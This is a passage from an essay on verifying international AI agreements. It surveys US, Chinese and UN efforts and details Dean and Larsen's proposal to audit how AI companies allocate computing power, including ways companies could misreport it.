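The US Commerce Department controlled exports, and its AI centre ran voluntary tests of new models, but neither effort involved building equipment that the Chinese government would trust. The White House accord in September gave companies a reason to hire auditors, but it didn't fund an international verification tool.

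Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. The agreement would also be extremely hard to verify. A tap might help establish which model recommended a target, but not whether an officer thought about the recommendation before approving it.

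The UN had even less to spend. Its best-known contribution is the advisory board's brief of June 2025, written by independent scientists who don't speak for the UN. They proposed starting with measures that don't need new chips, such as self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify. A developer might have to notify its government or an international body before training a very capable model, and the company renting it the chips would check that it had. The scientists considered this technically feasible but didn't address the politics. They expected sophisticated checks on the chip to take a few years.

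The brief is weaker evidence of a worldwide consensus than its UN origin suggests. Ammann and Dalrymple reviewed it, and the experts consulted included Baker, Brundage, Harack, Scher and Trager, all of whom had worked on the reports that Western think tanks and universities were publishing. The field is so small that the UN's scientists may well have chosen the right people, but they mostly heard from people already in it.

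| Government or body | Money, staff or legal powers | Statements and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | ARIA's two programmes, with about £109 million for related research; a £120 million programme for new chips; a well-funded institute that tests models | Milton's proposal for a verification team and joint experiments |
| US | Export licences and audits; a small centre that tests models if developers agree | The companies' accord on internal controls and auditors |
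| US and China together | No shared budget or staff in the accounts of the November talks | Agreement that some "joint guardrails" are necessary |
| UN | A board of independent scientists | Reporting through chip providers first, hardware checks later |

### The missing Chinese partner

Mainland China had a small community working on AI safety, but the Berkeley workshop's participants knew of almost nobody there working on verification for treaties. Cankaya's partial explanation is that the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe had not become a normal part of Chinese public debate, and that the country's leading AI companies mostly didn't express serious concern. The participants couldn't tell whether the companies were unworried or kept their worries private. They knew of exceptions, above all Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition over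 AI could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

This outside view comes from a meeting in California and would not include any work that the Chinese government kept secret. Chinese companies have also built useful parts of a verification system for their own reasons, including DeepSeek's software for exact reruns and Moonshot AI's vendor test. There seems to be no institution that would put such parts together for a treaty.

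Export controls may make it harder to create one. A Chinese researcher who proposed monitoring devices for Chinese data centres would have to explain how they differed from the tracking features that China's internet regulator objected to in Nvidia's chips. Joint work with an American laboratory would raise suspicions in both countries. Western donors can pay for their half of the Berkeley design, but they can't make Beijing trust the other half.

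### An audited record of computing power

In November 2026 Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal that needs neither new hardware nor a treaty. Each company would publish how it divides its computing power, and an outside auditor would check the figures. If a company had promised to slow down, the share it used to make its models more capable should fall. In one illustration, that share drops from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to customers.

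The company would first record every job and how many chip-hours it used. For a research job, the record would include the person responsible, the code, the data, and any other jobs or AI agents that the job had started. For a model answering questions, the record would include the account, the model and the number of tokens. The company would also record whether it later used the answers for training, because it might otherwise count producing training data as serving a customer.

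Chips differ in speed, so the company would convert all the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that make models more capable and those that don't. A job that includes both kinds of work would count as making models more capable, so a company couldn't exempt a training run by adding a safety experiment to it. The company would also estimate how much of its hardware was idle.

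Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The company would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from the research that it claims doesn't make models more capable. Larger projects would be more likely to appear in the sample. If 5% of this computing power really went to forbidden work, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is

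1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

The chance would be about 95% after two reports with separate samples. But the company would write the descriptions, so a reader would still have to recognise the forbidden project from an account designed to make it look harmless.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have a lot to gain from cheating. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure, but this figure does not come from a trial. Its importance also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If the error is six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reports using 20% might really be using 26%, almost a third more than it admits. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be no more than about 21%.

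Dean and Larsen worry most about two ways a company could cheat. It could get outside firms to do some of its research on computers that don't appear in its records, or it could put research in the wrong category. Neither requires an outright lie. For example, a manager under pressure might call a borderline project safety research, and colleagues might do the same with their own projects until the published figure meant very little. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither.

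The reports would first go into the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. The figures could later go into financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. A chief executive who risks punishment for a wrong number has a strong reason to check it before the auditor does. This is a sensible use of existing law, and it would cost far less than fitting taps to every data centre. It could still fail if executives lied or if employees deceived them.

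Promises of zero data retention, which make AI services easier to sell, would leave another gap in the audit because the record of a customer's job would contain no transcript. An auditor could see how many tokens the customer bought, but not whether the supposed customer was using them to produce training data for the developer.

The design depends on records that the company creates. That may be acceptable in the US, where auditors could question employees, a whistleblower could expose a second set of records, and a court could punish the people who kept it. It would be much less reassuring between rival states, because a government that wanted to cheat could order the company to falsify its records and protect everyone involved. Taps and power probes could help by showing when the recorded hours didn't match what the chips had done. They couldn't replace the auditor, because the same training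 run could be a safety experiment or a step towards a more capable model, and their measurements wouldn't show which it was.
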